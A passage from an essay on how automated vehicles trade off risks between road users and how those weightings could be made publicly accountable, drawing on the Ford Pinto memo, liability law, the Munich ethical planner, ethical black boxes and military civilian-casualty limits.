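|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
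| Burnt vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |

The benefits came to about $49.5 million. The changes would have cost about $137 million, or $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks.

Ford wrote the memo for NHTSA, to argue against a proposed regulation. It covered vehicles from all American manufacturers and dealt with rollovers, not rear-end crashes. The $200,000 was NHTSA's own estimate of what a death cost society and had nothing to do with what Ford expected to pay in court. Many people remember the memo as Ford's decision that paying burn victims would be cheaper than repairing the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that almost every detail of that account was wrong.

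The memo was not part of the evidence in the most famous Pinto trial. In 1978, a California jury in that case awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which were meant to punish Ford rather than compensate the victims. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million. The memo's absence doesn't clear Ford, because the jury heard that the company knew of inexpensive ways to protect the Pinto's fuel tank and had not used them.

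The memo's main weakness was that it put too low a value on preventing a death, although Ford used the official figure of its day. With the other figures unchanged, the modifications would have been worth their cost if preventing a death was worth more than about $690,000. That is roughly $5 million in 2025 prices, far below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses now.

### Punishing the company that did the sum

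In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to such calculations. He gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a carmaker whose faulty electrical design had led to fatal fires. Punitive awards tended to be larger when the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save than when it had done no such analysis. A company that used a higher value for each life, as regulators do, did worse than one that used the lower amount courts had been awarding.

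The second result is perverse because a company that places a higher value on life can face a larger punishment. Suppose one carmaker values a life at $1 million and another at $3 million. The second will pay for every safety measure the first would, and for many more. But if both reject a measure that costs $4 million per life saved, jurors who want the punishment to exceed the company's own value for a life will start from $1 million for the first carmaker and $3 million for the second.

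Viscusi's participants answered a questionnaire about a short description, whereas real jurors hear both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. His results are therefore better evidence of how jurors first react than of how much they would award. A company's lawyers would still have reason to worry about that reaction, and the easiest precaution is to avoid writing the trade-off down.

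This sits badly with the law of negligence. Casey describes a test that the American judge Learned Hand put into algebra, under which someone is negligent if he leaves out a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident and *L* is the loss it would cause. For the vehicles in the Pinto memo, *B* was $11 per vehicle and the expected loss avoided (*P* × *L*) was about $4, so by this test, using NHTSA's values, leaving out the change was not negligent. A company can hardly apply the test without comparing money with injuries, but jurors may punish it for making that comparison.

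Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, applied the Pinto case to automated cars in *The Trolley and the Pinto* (2017). The case fits these cars better than the trolley problem does, because engineers make their trade-offs in advance and for many vehicles at once. The trade-off can also be written into the driving program. If a car with the Munich planner injured a cyclist, her lawyer could show the jury the weights on equality and average risk, and ask why the company hadn't chosen others. If the program had instead learned by imitating drivers, the lawyer would have no written trade-off to show, although the program might have put her in more danger. Fear of juries could therefore push companies towards the programs that are hardest to inspect.

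### Cars that minimise liability

Casey thinks much of the debate about moral theories misses what will shape these programs. He argues that a company that wants to maximise profit will try to minimise only the harm it has to pay for. He borrows the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", a figure who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid paying damages and going to jail.

In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road in front of a driverless car. The car can hit them or swerve and overturn, which would injure its one passenger. Suppose each injury would lead to a $2 million claim. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm its car does, whoever was at fault. Hitting the teenagers would cost $10 million and swerving $2 million, so the car swerves. Where the law recognises contributory negligence, the teenagers get nothing because their own carelessness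 helped cause the crash. Hitting them would then cost the company nothing, so the car drives on, even though the moral facts are the same in both places.

Many American states instead reduce a victim's compensation in proportion to his share of the blame. If the teenagers were half to blame and could still recover half their damages, hitting them would cost $5 million, so the car would swerve. If they were more than 80 percent to blame, hitting them would cost less than swerving. The company would have to guess their share of the blame long before a jury decided it.

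Casey also gives the example of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which keeps closely to the posted speed limit on some roads. A slightly different speed would change the risk to millions of people, but hardly anyone expects Tesla to work out the morally right speed for every road, because the law already sets a limit.

Casey is probably right that companies will care more about damages than about moral philosophy. But Mercedes retreated from von Hugo's remark after bad publicity, before any such car could have injured anyone. Casey mentions media backlash, insurance and legal uncertainty as complications, and says they would make the cars' behaviour more nuanced but no more ethical. The German and EU bans on personal weighting work differently from damages, because a company that breaks them may lose permission to sell or operate the car. The bans matter most where damages would reward discrimination.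 Courts often base compensation partly on lost earnings, so a car that minimised payouts and could tell people's incomes would steer towards poorer people.

Casey concludes that citizens who dislike what the cars do should change the law instead of lecturing engineers. A legislature could, for instance, change the law on punitive damages to stop juries from treating a safety calculation as proof of recklessness if the company had used the official value of a statistical life. Companies would then have less reason to avoid writing down their trade-offs, and some reason to value a death at $14.2 million instead of at whatever a court was likely to award.

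## What public accountability for the numbers would require

Even if juries stopped punishing companies for writing down their trade-offs, the numbers would do the public little good unless outsiders could check them. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* reproduces a rare public example of such numbers from a Google patent. A driverless car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and its program calculates whether a better view is worth the danger of moving into the left lane. The program gives each bad event a magnitude, or harm score: 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, 20,000 for being hit by an oncoming vehicle, and 50 for interfering with a planned right turn.

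By these numbers, spoiling the turn is as bad as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Few companies would want to defend that trade-off in public. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples and that Google may never have used them, but anyone who reads the table can find the problem by dividing one number by another.

### What would have to be public

To check a real system, an outsider would need the harm scale and the data behind it, the aggregation rule and its weights, and the maximum acceptable risk. They would also need to know which features the program ignores and how often its predictions are wrong. The record should state which person or body approved each of these choices and how to contest it.

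Some entries are easy to fill in misleadingly. "Minimises risk" is incomplete without the method the program uses to reduce a path's many possible outcomes to one figure. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares several such methods and concludes that no path is best under all of them. Suppose a path has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing a cyclist and is otherwise harmless. If a death scores 1, the expected harm is 0.0002 and the worst case is 1. Another common measure, value at risk, is the level of harm that outcomes stay within with a chosen probability. At 99.9 percent, the value at risk is zero because the cyclist survives 99.98 percent of the time, so a company using this measure could truthfully report no risk.

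A maximum acceptable risk needs a unit. In Geisslinger's overtaking example, the limit was one in ten million for each two-second path. A car that ran that risk every two seconds would cause about one serious injury in 5,600 hours of driving. The EU's suggested limit is one death in ten million hours. The two limits cover different harms, and a car would seldom reach its limit, but a reader who saw only "one in ten million" could easily confuse them.

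A list of the features a program ignores can also be falsely reassuring. Goodall describes a car that stays farther behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a crash, mostly heavy ones. Over many trips, more of its crashes would involve small, cheap cars. If people on low incomes own most of those, the program puts them at a disadvantage even though it has no data on income. The record should therefore include crash results for each group of road users.

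### A specimen record

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built in Munich is a good test case because so much about it is public. This table fills in the record from their paper, their code and later work on the planner.

| Entry | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scale | Probability of at least a "serious" injury, based on speeds, masses, angle and point of impact | Supplied |
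| Data for the scale | US crash records from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System | Supplied |
| Aggregation rule | Weighted sum of average risk, inequality and worst harm, minus a deduction for responsibility | Supplied |
| Weights | Equal weights as an example, and 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35 from a survey of 247 people, but none for use on real roads | Partly supplied |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Test values from one in 1,000 to one in ten million | Blank |
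| Features ignored | Age, gender, quality of life and damage to property | Supplied |
| Prediction errors | Known sources of error, but no figure for how often predicted collisions happen | Partly supplied |
| Who approved each number | Nothing | Blank |
| How to contest a number | Nothing | Blank |

An outsider can test the completed entries as well as read them. The code is in TUMFTM's public repository *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, which has separate settings for the ethical, selfish and standard planners. Rerunning one planner on all 2,000 scenes takes about 48 hours with a graphics processor and ten parallel processes, and needs 200 gigabytes of disk space. A sceptical cycling group could double the weight on equality and check how that changes who gets hurt in the simulated scenes.

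The entry on errors is weaker. The prediction network assigns some probability to places where no vehicle could drive, so it underestimates the chance of a collision on the road. Geisslinger and colleagues also found that the harm in simulated crashes didn't fully match the predicted risks. They attributed this to the risk model and the small number of accidents.

They leave the choice of weights to "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users", and don't settle how much responsibility to assign for each kind of rule-breaking. But they also suggest letting individual users choose their own settings, which conflicts with relying on a consensus because a car's owner would then set the weight on a stranger's safety. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing safety, efficiency and ethics currently falls mainly to the vehicle's designer.

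### Four conditions borrowed from health care

Health insurers and public health services also have to justify limits that hurt some people. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for doing so fairly, which they called accountability for reasonableness:

- Publicity: the decisions and the reasons for them are open to everyone.
- Relevance: the reasons plausibly explain how the body is trying to meet people's varied needs with limited resources.
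- Revision: people can challenge a decision and have the dispute settled.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

The Munich record meets the first condition for its formula and partly meets the second. Its makers explain, for instance, that they left out personal characteristics to comply with ethics codes and the law in many countries. The record fails the last two conditions, which is acceptable for a research prototype but would not be for a car on sale. The UK's liver score does better on revision, since doctors could study the formula and criticise it in *The Lancet*.

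A process can meet all four conditions without showing which number is right. In the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo, two careful panels could choose slightly different equality weights, publish good reasons and hear appeals, and still disagree about who should bear the danger.

The conditions also fit a hospital better than a road. A patient refused a drug may win her appeal in time to take it, but a cyclist can't appeal in the tenth of a second a car takes to select its path, so a challenge can help only later cyclists. And while an insurer serves a defined group of members, a car endangers people who never enrolled in anything. Someone has to decide who speaks for them and which reasons count as relevant. If a carmaker organised this itself, it would probably hear mostly from its customers.

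### Recorders, standards and investigations

To examine a single decision, an investigator needs a record of it. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor. If the robot has a consequence engine, investigators could then replay the simulations it ran just before an accident, including those of actions it rejected.

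The draft standard for the recorder in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) requires much less. Each operational record needs little more than the time and a checksum, a number used to check whether the data have changed. Sensor readings, movements and the "robot decision code and reason" are all optional. The draft has no standard field for harm scores or weights, although manufacturers can add their own fields. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft does require the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, so an injured person would know whom to contact.

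Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions working models for two research robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. There is no public record of whether any commercial robot carries an ethical black box in 2026. Cars and trucks carry simpler event data recorders, which can record that a vehicle braked but not which other paths its software evaluated.

Recorders are useful only if someone investigates. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues describe the RoboTIPS project, which set out to test the ethical black box as part of wider inquiries into robot accidents. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* describes a plan to stage accidents with real robots and have volunteers play the victims, witnesses and investigators. Official investigators are at work in 2026, for example in NHTSA's inquiry into the Santa Monica crash, but they usually start from decisions that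 ended badly. A fleet may regularly pass too close to cyclists for months without causing a crash for them to investigate.

The transparency standard IEEE 7001 applies before anyone is hurt. Winfield and colleagues listed it as a draft in their 2019 overview, and the final version was published in 2022. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A regulator could demand a level for each group and test whether a machine reaches it. But a manufacturer can reach the lower levels for users by providing explanatory material, without publishing any weights. The standard is voluntary and companies don't have to report whether they follow it, so its uptake in 2026 is hard to judge.

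The European Commission's expert group on automated vehicles published 20 recommendations in 2020. Geisslinger and colleagues explain that the group treated dilemmas as extreme cases of ordinary risk management and wanted pedestrians and cyclists to have protection similar to that of other road users. TUM says the recommendations also include priority for the worst-off and a fair distribution of risk. The Munich team built its planner on this advice. The recommendations can supply the record with reasons but not numbers, so planners with equality weights of 0.1 and 0.5 could both claim to follow them.

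An independent auditor could supply some of the missing evidence by running a company's program through scenes the auditor chooses. Anyone can already do this with the Munich planner, but testing a commercial program requires the company's cooperation or a legal order. Winfield and colleagues also cite an objection by Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz that testing only a machine's decisions ignores the reasoning behind them. A car might pass every scene because it gives cyclists plenty of room, or only because all the cyclists in the test wore bright jackets.

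### Limits on civilian deaths

Armed forces have used numbers that the public can hardly check. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but they set no numerical limit. Some militaries have set their own figures. The US military has used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval. This value determines who may approve a strike, and a strike below it can still be unlawful. The values have varied between campaigns, and armed forces generally keep current ones secret. Outsiders have mostly learned of them later, from journalists and former officers.

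The roboticist Ronald Arkin, working with support from the US defence department, designed software that could have checked such limits. His ethical governor was to sit between a military robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It first blocked anything the laws of war or the mission's rules prohibited. It then looked for a weapon and a firing position that would hit the target without too much harm to civilians. In simplified form, an option *o* passes this second check if

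$$\hat{c}(o) \le L(m)$$

where *ĉ(o)* is the estimated number of civilian casualties and *L(m)* is the limit for a target of military importance *m*. If no option passes, the robot may not fire. Arkin tried the governor in simulations that placed a pilotless vehicle at various distances from its targets and from hospitals and homes. Winfield and colleagues call it the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor, and note that he had not tested it on real robots.

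Suppose the estimate for a strike is 12 and the limit is 5, so the governor blocks it. If a commander raises the limit to 20, the same program allows the strike, and its logic is still correct. It would also allow the strike under the old limit if the intelligence left out a family in the basement and the estimate came out at 4.

Armed forces have a serious reason to keep the limit secret, because an enemy who knew it could protect himself by keeping enough civilians nearby. But this reason applies only to the current limit. A government could still say who is allowed to set it, publish old limits after a war, and compare the deaths its officers predicted with the deaths that occurred. The public would learn more from that comparison than from the limit alone, and an enemy would learn much less that he could exploit.

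### Reasons to keep the numbers private

People could also exploit a car's rules without seeing them published. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* suggests that children might notice that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it, which could annoy passengers and eventually lead someone to disable the safeguards. The children would learn this by watching cars, so keeping the rules secret wouldn't stop them. It would mostly keep the information from people who wanted to check the rules.

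Trade secrets are a better objection. The same paper predicts that manufacturers will treat how a robot reaches ethical decisions as proprietary, even when lawyers need to understand it in court. But a company has probably invested far more in recognising pedestrians and predicting their movements than in choosing a few weights, so publishing the weights would reveal little of commercial value. It could publish the weights, its harm scale and its crash results, and show the rest to inspectors in confidence. The public would have to trust the inspectors, but that is better than having to trust the company alone.

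Publishing a harm score of 0.1 for the child in Santa Monica may suggest that someone has measured it. The EPA gave a similar reason for no longer putting a price on deaths from air pollution. The remedy is to publish a range and the score at which the decision changes. In the example of the child and the cyclist, the car steers if the child's score is above about 0.089 and brakes if it is below. If the evidence supports anything from 0.05 to 0.15, readers can see that the evidence doesn't settle the choice and that someone has to justify the choice on other grounds.

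Publicity can also make decisions worse. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) shows that even rational citizens may reward bad decisions and punish good ones if they are poorly informed, which gives officials who answer to them a reason to choose badly. A carmaker could likewise be tempted to choose a planner that treats everyone equally because it would be easy to advertise. In Geisslinger's simulations, the planner that pursued only equality caused about a third more total harm than the one that minimised average risk. Publishing weights without results would encourage such choices. Publishing both would help, but mainly if an organisation had the time to study them, since few buyers will.

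Learned systems pose the hardest problem, because they may have no explicit weights to publish. Roff wants engineers to disclose how they get a program to learn and to trade off its objectives. This is easy for some learned driving systems, such as the one Li and Okhrin (2025) trained with a written formula that penalizes risk. Their method also repeats rare, dangerous events more often during training, which affects what the program learns, so the record should include both the formula and the rule for repetition.

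A program that only imitates human drivers has no such formula, and an explanation after the event can't fully replace one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* points out that a network may weigh a million features, and that any account short enough to read will leave out nearly all of them. So the record would have to report what the program did in thousands of published scenes. Those scenes should match the program's actual work, since a language model's exchange rates between lives can shift from one writing task to another. The entry for weights would stay blank, but the company could still fill in the names of the people who chose which drivers the program would imitate and those who decided it was ready for the road.
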